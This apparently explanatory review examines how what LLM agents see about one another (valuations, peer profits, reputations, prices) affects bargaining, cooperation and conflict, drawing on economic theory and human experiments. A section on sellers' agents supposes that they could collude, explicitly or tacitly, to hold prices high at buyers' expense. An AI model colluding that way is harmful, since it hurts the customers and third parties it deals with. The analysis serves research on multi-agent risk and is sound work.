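# How Information Sharing Among AI Agents Affects Cooperation and Conflict

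## What AI agents can learn about one another

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and lets it act over many steps, for instance by sending messages, making offers and closing deals. LLM agents now do this alongside other LLM agents, which may serve other people or firms. How such a group behaves depends partly on what each agent knows about the others: what they want, what they did, what they earned and how they treated past partners. This knowledge can help agents reach a deal or share a burden, but it can also lead them to bargain harder, keep prices high at a customer's expense, or walk away from a trade that would have suited both sides.

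A small market will serve as the example. A seller's agent offers an item that costs its owner 60 to supply. It faces a buyer's agent whose owner values the item at 100. These numbers are their reservation prices, the worst price each would still accept, and each agent knows only its own. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off, so there is a gain of 40 to divide. Ten similar pairs are bargaining nearby. This seller's last item went for 74, a profit of 14. Before the talks start, whoever runs the market could tell the seller's agent any of five things:

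- the buyer's value, 100;
- the prices at which the other pairs settled, which ran from 76 to 88;
- what the other sellers' agents earned, the best of them 28;
- how this buyer's agent treated earlier sellers (twice it agreed on a price and then tried to reopen it);
- the other sellers' current asking prices, mostly around 90.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, call such a choice an information policy, the rule that sets what each agent sees about the others, in what detail and when. The operator chooses the level of detail, for example by revealing that the buyer's value is 100 or only that it exceeds the seller's cost.

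### Informative and comparative data

Shared data are informative when they help an agent predict the results of its choices. For example, a seller's agent that knows earlier deals settled between 76 and 88 can guess that an offer of 85 has a fair chance of being accepted and that 99 has almost none. If the agent expects, from the buyer's record, that the buyer will reopen the deal, it can ask for immediate payment. Rivals' asking prices help it estimate how much it can ask before the buyer tries another seller.

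These items reduce different kinds of uncertainty. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes uncertainty about what other agents will do from uncertainty about their private information, and names both as prime causes of failed cooperation. The buyer's record mostly helps predict what the buyer will do, while the figure of 100 is private information.

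Erdogan and colleagues distinguish value discovery, finding a trade that benefits the parties, from value capture, securing a larger share of the benefit for oneself. Knowing the buyer's value helps with both, but the two aims can conflict. A seller's agent that knows the buyer's value is 100 knows a deal is possible and can also demand 98. The buyer's own agent needs the same number to decide when to accept and when to leave. Informative data can therefore lead to hard bargaining even without rivalry or envy. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, exact values raised the gains of some models and lowered those of others.

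Comparative data show an agent how its results compare with others'. Suppose an operator tells a seller's agent only that its last profit was the lowest among eleven sellers. The agent learns that others found better prices, but not what those prices were. If it cares only about its own profit, it has little reason to react. A strong reaction would suggest that it is pursuing something besides profit or has misread the situation.

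Some experiments come close to isolating the effect of learning one's standing relative to a peer. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight LLMs for envy-like behaviour. Each model chose among four ways of allocating points to itself and a peer, and then learned whether it was leading or lagging. The model already had a table of the points each option gave, so this signal could add little information beyond its relative standing.

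Most real figures are partly informative and partly comparative. If all sellers have a cost of 60, the best-paid seller's profit of 28 means that some buyer paid 88, which is as useful as seeing the price. A seller who made 14 also learns that it did half as well. If costs differ and nobody publishes them, the profit is less informative, because 28 could mean a price of 88 with a cost of 60 or a price of 78 with a cost of 50, but the seller who made 14 can still make the same comparison. Prices can be comparative too, since any agent that knows the costs can subtract them to find its peers' profits. "Informative" and "comparative" are best read as two effects that one piece of data can have, in varying proportions, and an experiment that shows agents their peers' profits will usually mix them.

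Economists have encountered this problem in data on people. Clark, Kristensen and Westergård-Nielsen (2009), in *Job Satisfaction and Co-worker Wages*, found that workers were more satisfied when others in the same establishment earned more, despite considerable earlier evidence that people dislike having less than others. They argued that a colleague's pay provokes jealousy but also signals what a worker may earn later, and that the signal had the stronger effect in their data. They measured satisfaction, not behavior, so the result doesn't show how either effect would change a negotiation.

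In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) separated the two effects by working with a financial brokerage and randomizing whether clients who had chosen to buy an asset actually got it. A peer who hears that a client wanted the asset can learn from that choice, but if the purchase did not go through, the peer has no possession to keep up with. A similar test in the small market would show some sellers' agents a list of settled prices without names, and others a rank without prices.

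Access to useful information also doesn't guarantee that an agent will benefit from it. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), ten agents spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options whose average payoffs they had to learn by trial. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe its peers, so the peers' results contained useful information. LLM agents that could see their peers' results did not benefit. The models were small (14 to 20 billion parameters), and stronger ones may do better.

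### Watching, talking and choosing to reveal

The seller's agent can learn about others through observation or communication. Observation means seeing what others did or earned without exchanging messages with them, for example by reading a public list of closed deals. Communication means exchanging messages, which may be false or incomplete. When the buyer's agent falsely writes that it cannot pay more than 75, the seller's agent has to judge whether to believe it.

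In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), agents could see certain other agents' past actions but never their payoffs, and they could not send messages. This design also let the researchers separate two networks that usually overlap: the interaction network, which determines who deals with whom, and the observation network, which determines who can see whose past behaviour. In the small market, the operator could let one seller's agent watch three rivals and another watch all ten, while every agent kept bargaining with the same buyer.

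Agents can observe one another through very limited information. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents decided one after another whether to recommend songs. Those in the influence conditions saw how many recommendations each song had already received, but nothing else about the earlier agents.

Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents it has not yet dealt with. It can spread through observation, as when the seller's agent looks up the buyer's two reopened deals in a public record. It can also spread through gossip, which is a message reporting on an absent agent's conduct, as when another seller's agent writes that this buyer is unreliable. The gossip may be honest, or it may come from a seller who wants to keep a generous buyer to itself. *Bias Cascade* (2026), which reran human studies with LLM agents,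 treated such channels as separate conditions. It compared public with private reputation, gossip with private reports, visible with invisible wealth, and public with private records of market prices.

It also matters who decides whether information is shared. In many experiments, a designer writes the information into each agent's instructions, and the agents have no say. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify this as information design, in which a central party structures what everyone learns. They contrast it with arrangements that let agents disclose and verify private facts themselves. Agents left to themselves have reasons to withhold information, and those that want to share it may be unable to prove it. Hammond and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car. The seller knows the car is good and would gladly prove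 it, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so the car may go unsold.

Even a believable disclosure can hurt the one who makes it. Suppose the buyer does not mind a late delivery, and late delivery would cut the seller's cost from 60 to 50. If the buyer's agent mentions this, the gain to be divided grows from 40 to 50. If it also reveals that the buyer would pay up to 100, the seller can take most of that gain. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) reports two experiments with people on this tension. Information can help negotiators maximise their joint gain when the issues allow trades that benefit both sides, but revealing one's preferences put a negotiator at a disadvantage. Experienced negotiators beat novices by a wide margin, most of all when the parties were mainly dividing a fixed amount.

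### Cooperation, conflict and collusion

Welfare here measures how well a group does. It is the sum of all agents' gains in a game or market, and does not refer to wellbeing. A deal at 80 gives the seller and the buyer 20 each, while a deal at 98 gives the seller 38 and the buyer 2. Welfare is 40 in both cases, and zero if the talks fail. The maximum across all eleven pairs is 440, and three failed negotiations would reduce that to 320.

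Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly. When agents' goals differ but are not wholly opposed, an outcome counts as conflict if some alternative would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Wars, lawsuits and failed sales all qualify. If a seller's agent holds out for 95 and the buyer's agent will not pay more than 70, there is no sale, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have left both better off. A deal at 98 is lopsided but is not conflict, because no other price would help the buyer without hurting the seller. Lopsided deals and failed sales are still related, because an agent that does not know its counterpart's limit has to weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, and the harder it pushes, the more often it will end up with no deal.

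Cooperation is hardest to get in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act that way. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) gave its agents a simple version in which two neighbours each choose green or brown. If both choose green, each earns 7, and if both choose brown, each earns 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose brown earns 10 and the other earns 0. A selfish agent chooses brown because it never earns less than green and earns 3 more when the neighbour chooses green, but two selfish agents both earn nothing.

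The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Agents choose how much to contribute to a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose four agents hold 10 points each and the pool doubles. If everyone contributes everything, the pool grows from 40 to 80 and each agent receives 20. If one agent keeps its 10, the pool grows from 30 to 60 and each agent receives 15, so the free-rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. If nobody contributes, each agent is left with 10. Each point contributed returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor. If the four can see one another's past contributions, either generosity or free-riding might spread, and Ilami and Heydari point out that theory alone does not settle which.

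Sellers also face a social dilemma, but outsiders should hope they fail to solve it. Suppose two sellers with costs of 60 per item each ask 95, and two buyers each value the item at 100. Each seller makes one sale and earns 35. If one seller drops its price to 90 and has a second item to sell, it can win both buyers and earn 60, while its rival earns nothing. If the sellers keep undercutting each other until both ask 65, each earns 5. They do better by cooperating at 95, but each buyer then keeps 5 instead of 35. Such cooperation at the expense of others is called collusion. Total welfare does not change as long as both buyers still buy. But if one of them values the item at only 90, a price of 95 shuts that buyer out, and a gain of 30 is lost.

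Lawyers and economists often call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. The sellers' agents might collude explicitly by agreeing on a price of 95 in messages, or tacitly by watching one another's asking prices and no longer undercutting, because the others would see any cut at once and match it. Current asking prices thus help a seller's agent predict its own sales and can also help sellers as a group keep prices high.

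Transparency meant to help buyers has done harm in this way. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for an intergovernmental committee on competition, describes a public initiative in Denmark that led to the publication of individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, though no one alleged an explicit cartel, and Denmark later dropped the requirement. According to the note, intended future prices are generally the most sensitive, and past prices raise fewer concerns the older they are.

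### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, buyers' and sellers' AI agents negotiated with each other mainly in laboratory experiments. Erdogan and colleagues now point to Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers and to Project Deal, in which Anthropic's Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of the company's employees. A study described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that in simulated retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 percent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's.

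The OECD notes that automated price monitoring has also cut the cost of observing rivals' posted prices to almost nothing. Language models will probably make it easier to turn company filings, earnings calls and the trade press into intelligence about competitors. What agents can see also matters to operators of shared systems, because it may be one of the few things they can still set. They often cannot choose who trades with whom or what each party stands to earn.

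## What theory predicts when information is shared

When an operator controls only what agents see, showing more to an agent that decides alone cannot make it worse off on average. Suppose the seller's agent, with its cost of 60, can make one final offer to a buyer that accepts any price up to its limit, and that the limit is equally likely to be 75 or 100. Asking 75 guarantees a profit of 15. Asking 100 earns 40 half the time, or 20 on average, so the agent asks 100. If the operator passes on a tip about the limit that is right four times in five, the agent asks 100 after a high tip and 75 after a low one, and its average profit rises to 23.5. If the operator reveals the exact limit, the average rises to 27.5.

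The mathematician David Blackwell turned this intuition into a theorem. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended it to sources of information with any number of possible outcomes. As Kosenko (2021) restates it, every decision-maker who maximises expected utility prefers one source to another exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. The tip is a garbled copy of the exact limit. An agent that knew the limit could do just as well as with the tip by flipping the answer at random one time in five, so knowing the limit cannot leave it worse off.

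The guarantee assumes that the agent uses information competently. The small models in *From Solo to Social Learning* did not do this with their peers' results. The guarantee also assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the agent knows more. In Akerlof's used-car example, the buyer is wary because the seller knows the car's condition. If neither knew it, the car could sell at the price of an average one.

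### How more information can hurt a group

Public information can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks next year and the other none, and that the weather is equally likely to favor either one. If they agree now to share equally, each is sure of 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none. The average is still 50, but a farmer who dislikes risk is worse off. Comparing total harvests would miss this harm, because the total is 100 sacks either way.

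Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, argued that a community of risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, because early news would prevent them from insuring against the outcome. The same news doesn't cause this harm after they have traded, so the timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. He also noted that the conclusion weakens when people produce goods as well as trade them. A farmer who hears the forecast early can plant a better crop, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance.

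Hirshleifer's numerical example also shows why an agent may want information that is useless to the group. Identical traders each expect 200 units of corn next year in a good state and 80 in a bad one, and they can trade claims on either. If only one trader learns that the good state is coming, it can sell its bad-state claims, which the others don't know are worthless, and end up with 333 units. The extra 133 units come entirely from its trading partners. If everyone learns the same thing at once, prices adjust before anyone can profit, and each trader ends up with its original 200.

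Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found another way an announcement can do harm, which does not depend on risk aversion. In market terms, each seller's agent sets a price for the coming week and wants it close to the unknown price buyers will really pay. Each agent has a private estimate of that price, and all see the same public estimate. The agents also compete to match one another's prices more closely than their peers do. A fraction r of each agent's payoff depends on this contest, and the rest on accuracy. One agent's gain in the contest is another's loss, so only accuracy matters for the group as a whole.

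The public estimate is useful in both parts of the game, since it carries news about buyers and also helps each agent predict what the others will choose. Let α be the precision of the public estimate (one divided by the variance of its error) and β the precision of each private one. An agent that cared only about accuracy would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own rule, the weight is larger:

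α / (α + (1 − r)β)

With r = 0.75 and β = 1, the group's loss, measured as the average squared distance between the agents' choices and the truth, is 1 without a public estimate. Suppose the agents also receive a poor public estimate with a precision of one eighth. Agents that cared only about accuracy would give it a weight of one ninth and reduce the loss to 0.89. Agents in the contest give it a weight of one third, and its errors distort their choices enough to raise the loss to 1.33, even though each agent is responding sensibly to the others.

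Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) worked through the same model and concluded that it mostly favours transparency. Making public information more precise does harm only if agents give the contest more than half the weight and the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. In the example above, a public estimate half as precise as the private ones brings the loss back to 1, and an equally precise one lowers it to 0.68. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its large research staff, would know so much less than a single firm.

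In their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted that he had opened a debate about the size of the effect. James and Lawler (2007) then added the central bank's own policy actions to the model and found that disclosing the bank's information was always undesirable.

Svensson's defence may be weaker for a market of AI agents. An operator that publishes the average of a few deals has no large research staff, and may know less about a particular buyer than the agent negotiating with that buyer. Private estimates may also get worse over time because, as Morris and Shin point out, agents that give them less weight have less reason to pay for good ones.

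The direction of the error depends on the game. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) studied a broader class of games and found that agents respond more strongly to public information when each gains from acting like the others, which makes the group's behaviour more volatile. Morris and Shin found that agents rely too heavily on private information when they gain from differing, as when each wants to avoid a crowded venue. Ilami and Heydari built their experiments on the work of Hirshleifer and of Morris and Shin, hypothesising that observation links LLM agents' choices and so spreads whatever behaviour is already common.

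### How secrecy can block a good deal

Keeping information private can also prevent worthwhile deals. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. They showed that if both take part voluntarily and can misstate their valuations, generally no trading procedure can complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

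A variant of the small market shows why. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 100 or 65, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 95. Every combination allows a worthwhile deal except a value of 65 with a cost of 95. A mediator wants to arrange every worthwhile deal, so it asks the buyer for its value and the seller for its cost.

A buyer with a value of 100 can claim a value of 65. It will then trade only when the seller's cost is 60, which happens half the time, but it will pay no more than 65 on average, because a buyer who really had a value of 65 would refuse to pay more. The lie therefore earns it at least 35 half the time, or 17.5 on average, and the mediator must leave it at least that much to make honesty worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a seller with a cost of 60 could claim 95, so it must also gain at least 17.5. Half of all buyers and half of all sellers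 are in this position, so the mediator must provide an average of at least 17.5 per pair. The deals create gains of 40, 5, 5 and 0 in the four equally likely cases, or 12.5 on average. That leaves the mediator at least 5 short per pair, so without a subsidy some worthwhile deals have to fail.

The loss can be modest. If each side could only accept or reject a fixed price of 80, they would lose the two deals worth 5 but keep the one worth 40, capturing 10 of the available 12.5. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the loss from private information is at most half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

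The theorem also depends on the assumption that a party's wealth does not affect what it will pay for the item. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption and found cases in which two parties with private information can trade efficiently. A conference version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The problem is therefore likely to be worst when each seller's agent is tied to a single buyer, as in the small market, and milder when all eleven pairs can trade with one another.

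Revealing both valuations would remove the reason to lie about them, though the two sides would still have to agree on a price.

### What agents do with news of others' dealings

Learning about dealings between other agents can change how an agent behaves, even if it learns nothing about its current partner's valuation. In the simplest case, the donation game, one agent can give up an amount c to give another a larger benefit b, and the recipient may never be able to repay. Helping can still be worthwhile if third parties hear about it and treat the helper better as a result, which is called indirect reciprocity.

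In 1998 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how far the news has to travel. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to have refused help before, and each agent gives once and receives once per round. An agent that always helps receives b and pays c, which leaves it with b − c. An agent that always refuses pays nothing. With probability q its potential helper knows its record and turns it away, and otherwise it receives b, so it averages (1 − q)b. Helping is the better policy when

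b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that helps earns 2 per round. One that refuses earns 2.4 if a potential helper knows its record one time in five, but only 1.5 if the helper knows it one time in two. Helping earns more than refusing once that probability exceeds one third, even among strangers who never meet again. A small increase that leaves the probability below one third gives a selfish agent no reason to start helping.

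The calculation assumes that records are accurate and that the others keep punishing refusals. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, in their review of earlier research, that the second assumption is fragile. If a record shows only whether an agent helped, an agent that rightly turns away a known refuser gets the same bad mark as a selfish one, so punishing damages the punisher's own reputation. Under more stable rules, the mark also depends on whom the agent refused. Under one such rule, Stern Judging, an agent earns a good mark for refusing a badly behaved agent and a bad mark for helping it.

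In the small market, the buyer's two reopened deals would look different if both sellers had shipped the wrong item, so a reputation system needs some context as well as reach. It also needs agents that can find the cooperative policy. Lin and colleagues report that in earlier work, public reputation labels did not get reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, to cooperate from scratch. The researchers had to add agents with fixed strategies or give the learners a bonus. In their own tests, Lin and colleagues found that several standard learning methods settled on the same action whatever the partner's record. A method that traced how an action would affect later partners reached 99 percent of the full-cooperation benchmark.

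#### Copying the top earner

An agent may also use news of others more crudely, by copying whoever earned most. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo, in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), showed that sellers in a shared market who do this, with occasional random experiments, end up near competitive prices, even though each step toward those prices can lower everyone's profit.

Suppose two sellers, each with a cost of 60 per unit, choose how much to bring to the same market. The price is 120 minus the total number of units. If each brings 15 units, the price is 90 and each earns 450, the most they can earn together. If each brings 20, the price is 80 and each earns 400. Sellers who each choose their best response to the other's quantity would settle on 20.

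Now suppose one seller tries 25 units while the other stays at 20. The price falls to 75. The first seller's profit drops from 400 to 375, so it did worse than before, but the other seller now earns only 300. A seller that copies whoever earned most will switch to 25, and both will then earn 250. This can repeat until each brings 30 units, the price reaches 60 and neither makes a profit. The process stops there because a seller that brings 35 loses more than its rival, and one that brings 25 earns less than its rival, so neither change would be copied.

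When sellers copy the top earner, the price falls and more trades occur, which benefits buyers and raises welfare. In the public-goods game, copying the top earner does harm because the top earner is the free-rider.

The effect depends largely on whether agents copy their direct rivals. Suppose each seller sees only sellers in other markets, where every seller brings 20 units and earns 400. The experimenter, with its profit of 375, no longer looks successful, so nobody copies it. An operator could therefore weaken the effect by changing whose results each agent sees, without hiding all profits.

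#### Disliking being behind

Copying treats a peer's profit as a guide to action. A peer's profit can also matter in itself. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that some people lose satisfaction when others have more than they do, and also, usually less strongly, when others have less. For an agent whose peers all earn more than it does, the formula reduces to

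utility = own gain − weight × (peers' average gain − own gain).

Suppose the seller's agent in the small market receives a final offer of 75. It would gain 15 and the buyer would gain 25. With a weight of 2 on the gap between their gains, the deal's utility to the agent is 15 − 2 × (25 − 15) = −5. If the agent refuses, both sides get nothing and its utility is 0, so it refuses a deal that would have earned it 15. It would do the same at any weight above 1.5.

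Refusing is the better choice in the example because it also takes the 25 away from the buyer. If the 25 belongs instead to each of ten other sellers whose deals have already closed, refusing doesn't change their profits. The agent then has 0 against their 25, and the formula gives 0 − 2 × 25 = −50, which is far worse than −5, so it should accept. Dislike of being behind can explain a refusal here only with an extra assumption, for example that the agent stops comparing itself with others once it refuses. An agent that rejects 15 after seeing richer peers may also just be using their profits as information and holding out for a better price.

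### Misjudging others from a biased sample

All these mechanisms assume that agents interpret what they see correctly. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, study agents that mistake the part of a population they can see for the whole. Their model, Connected Minds, builds on an older idea that players reason to different depths. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Each player assumes that everyone else is at a lower level.

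In the standard version, a player knows the true proportions of the levels below it. In Connected Minds, it mostly sees players slightly below its own level. A level-k player's belief about the share of players at level h is proportional to

p^(k−h) × f(h),

where f(h) is the true share and p, between 0 and 1, measures how far the player can see. At p = 1 the belief is accurate. As p approaches 0, the player comes to believe that everyone is exactly one level below it.

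Suppose that, of all players below level 3, half are at level 0, 30 percent at level 1 and 20 percent at level 2, for an average level of 0.7. With p = 0.5, a level-3 player believes the shares are about 26, 32 and 42 percent, for an average of about 1.16. Deeper reasoning does not correct this overestimate. If the true levels follow a Poisson distribution (a common choice for counts) with a mean of τ, the most sophisticated players behave as if the mean were τ/p, which is twice the true mean when p is 0.5.

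Ebrahimi and colleagues make opposite recommendations for two settings. When players respond to more effort from others with more of their own, and more sophisticated players try harder, showing each player only a small part of the population raises total effort. They call this the Escalation Principle. For instance, a contest platform that shows entrants only their closest rivals hides the many weak competitors whose presence might have led the best entrants to relax. When agents need to coordinate, they recommend showing everyone the whole population, because agents with similar beliefs make similar choices.

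Their case for transparency in coordination games has a weak point. They use a game in which players guess two thirds of the average guess, and they claim that transparency both narrows the spread of guesses and moves the average towards zero. Their formula supports the first claim but suggests that transparency raises the average. In the example above, level-0 players guess 50 on average, and a level-3 player guesses about 23 with the narrow view and about 27 with the full one. With greater transparency, a player sees others as less sophisticated and so guesses higher.

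Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the model is also hard to test from behaviour alone. Sophisticated players with a full view and less sophisticated players with a narrow one can make almost the same choices. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what players see while holding their incentives fixed.

### Where the predictions conflict

The classical results about valuations and announcements depend on informative data. In Hirshleifer's argument and in Myerson and Satterthwaite's, no agent cares how its gains compare with those of others. Morris and Shin's agents compete over how close they come to one another, but they never see each other's payoffs, and the public estimate matters because it helps them predict. Indirect reciprocity also depends on informative data, since an agent's record helps others predict its conduct or gives them a reason to withhold help.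 Dislike of being behind depends on comparative data. To copy the top earner, agents need a ranking that identifies it and a description of what it did. The distortion in Connected Minds can affect either kind of data because it comes from which agents are visible.

In the small market as first described, where each seller has its own buyer, several of these mechanisms would have the same effect. Suppose a seller earns 14, and the operator tells it that the best-paid seller closed at 88 and earned 28. The seller will ask for more next time whether it learns about prices, copies the top earner, or resents being behind. A rise in asking prices would therefore not show which mechanism caused it.

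The predictions diverge when sellers compete for the same buyers. Copying the top earner drives prices down, even though every seller ends up earning less. Prices fall less if each seller responds only to its own expected profit, which in the example leads each to bring 20 units. Visible prices can also support tacit collusion, which keeps prices high. Publishing the same price list could therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on how the sellers' agents use it.

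Sharing information has similarly opposed effects on public goods. If agents can see who contributed, indirect reciprocity gives each of them a reason to contribute, provided that future partners check the record often enough. But free-riding spreads if agents can see who earned the most and copy them. An operator cannot cleanly separate these effects by publishing contributions and hiding earnings, because any agent that knows the rules can calculate earnings from contributions. Hiding more information may even help. Morris and Shin cite Siew Hong Teoh's model of voluntary contributions, in which uncertainty improves welfare.

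The two accounts of coordination also reach different conclusions because they consider different kinds of information. In Connected Minds, Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend full transparency about the other agents, since seeing more of them corrects a biased sample. Morris and Shin found that public information can do harm when it concerns the outside world and contains errors, which agents amplify by relying on it together. A list of recent deals provides both kinds of information. It shows a seller's agent how others behave, and it gives all the sellers the same imperfect estimate of what buyers will pay.

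## What human experiments show about informative and comparative feedback

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone reacted to a colleague's salary because the figure was useful or because it invited a comparison. Experimenters can hold the money at stake constant and change only what people see. The most revealing designs either show people a figure that a purely selfish person could not use, or present the same facts in two formats. The results provide a baseline for comparison with LLM agents, but they do not predict how those agents will behave. In *Bias Cascade*, the best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the direction of effects found in human studies, but only 0.453 when simulated participants had to reproduce them.

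### When bargainers know each other's prizes

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, review an experiment they published in 1979. Two strangers at separate computer terminals exchanged messages and tried to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal cash prize. If time ran out without an agreement, neither player won anything. In one game, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second player's was $3.75. In some pairs both players knew both prizes, while in others each player knew only their own.

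Standard bargaining theory predicts an even split of the tickets in both conditions. A player who cares only about their own winnings wants as many tickets as possible, whether the prize is large or small, and would rather have one ticket than none. Knowing the other player's prize therefore doesn't help a player work out how few tickets the other would accept. In the small market, by contrast, the buyer's value sets the highest price the buyer will pay.

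The prizes still affected the agreements when players knew both. In the eight pairs whose players each knew only their own prize, the first player received on average 2.5 fewer tickets than the second. In the eleven pairs whose players knew both prizes, the first player received on average 34.6 more, a split of about 67 to 33. A split of 75 to 25 would have made their expected winnings equal, so the average agreement fell between equal tickets and equal expected winnings. Agreements also varied about four times as much when both prizes were known.

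A follow-up with 184 games replaced the tickets with chips. In some conditions a chip was worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. When both players knew this, the one whose chips were worth less received 42 more chips on average. In the other conditions the average gap was about three chips or less. Players who did not know what the other's chips were worth tended to divide the chips equally, even when each chip one player gained meant two fewer for the other. Players seem to have compared themselves on whatever measure both could see.

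Anonymity may have left more room for disagreement about which scale to use. In an earlier face-to-face experiment by Nydegger and Owen, all ten pairs with unequal chip values split the money exactly equally.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied what each player knew about the prizes. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each always knew their own. According to Crawford's (2013) summary in *Behavioural Economics*, agreements depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If not, agreements clustered around an even split of the 100 tickets, but if so, they moved more than halfway towards giving the $5 player 80 tickets, which would have made the players' expected winnings equal.

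Players could tell each other their prizes, but the $20 players usually kept quiet when only they knew both prizes. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most settled for half the tickets. Crawford argues that the $20 players' secrecy is hard to explain if people were simply trying to be fair. The $20 players apparently understood that revealing their prize would give the other side a reason to ask for more.

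This makes informative and comparative data harder to separate. If everyone is selfish, the other player's prize is almost purely comparative information. But when people expect each other to care about the comparison, they can also use the prize to help predict what the other side will demand.

It also matters whether players know who is informed. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the share of Roth and Murnighan's negotiations that ended without a deal:

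| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who was informed | Players did not know who was informed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Crawford says disagreements were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they did not know who was informed. The table supports the second claim only where the $5 player knew both prizes, and there the uncertainty raised the failure rate by 9 to 14 percentage points. One plausible reason is that a $20 player who heard a demand for more than half the tickets could not tell whether the $5 player knew the prizes or was bluffing.

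Crawford sees the underlying problem as one of coordination. Almost any split is better for both players than no deal, so each player's best demand depends on what the other will insist on. When players know only about the tickets, an even split is the obvious answer. If they also know the prizes, equal money becomes a second answer, and a pair can fail to agree if each player holds out for a different one. More information can therefore change who gains and cause talks to fail, even when both sides fully understand the game.

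*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes an experiment closer to the small market. A buyer who knew their own value offered a price to a seller who knew their own cost, and the experiment varied whether each also knew the other's figure. The title's conclusion fits Roth and Malouf's results. But a seller's cost also sets the lowest price worth accepting, so this design doesn't separate the information's practical use from its effect on fairness.

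### When people learn what others were offered

People also compare themselves with others in the same position, as a seller's agent might compare its deal with those of the ten other sellers. *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) studied this with 228 people. In the game, a proposer offered a responder part of a sum of money. Both received their shares if the responder accepted and nothing if the responder refused. Each person played five rounds, with a new partner each time.

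The sum to be divided was always $30. Some responders knew this, while others knew only that $10 and $30 had been equally likely. (The paper's abstract gives the smaller sum as $15.) Some responders also learned the average offer in the current round before deciding whether to accept their own. Proposers did not see the average, but they could anticipate how responders would use it.

When responders did not know the sum, information about the average offer raised the mean offer from $8.12 to $10.24. Part of this increase could have come from what the average revealed about the sum, since an average above $10 would rule out the smaller one. When responders knew the sum, the mean offer still rose, from $10.75 to $12.46. This second comparison isolates the comparative effect much better, because responders already knew how much money was available and could not use the average to negotiate,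 since the offer was final.

The effect took time to appear. With the sum known, first-round offers were nearly the same, at $11.74 with the average and $11.64 without it. By the fifth round, offers were $12.52 with the average and $10.14 without it, mostly because offers gradually fell in the group without the average. In the last round, 44 percent of proposers offered an even split when responders could see the average, compared with 18 percent when they could not.

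Responders also refused more often at a given offer size when they were shown the average. Bohnet and Zeckhauser estimate that showing it raised the chance of refusal by about 17 percentage points. Higher offers partly offset this. Across the five rounds, about 16 percent of deals failed when responders knew both the sum and the average, compared with 10 percent when they knew only the sum. When the sum was hidden, 22 percent failed with the average shown and 13 percent without it, but the paper found no significant difference in any single round. Social comparison clearly moved money from proposers to responders, but the evidence that it reduced their combined earnings is weaker.

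Bohnet and Zeckhauser argue that envy of other responders cannot explain the refusals, since refusing only puts a responder further behind. They conclude that the average drew attention to the norm that people in the same position deserve the same treatment. But the design leaves open that a responder may have refused in order to punish a proposer who was stingier than the rest.

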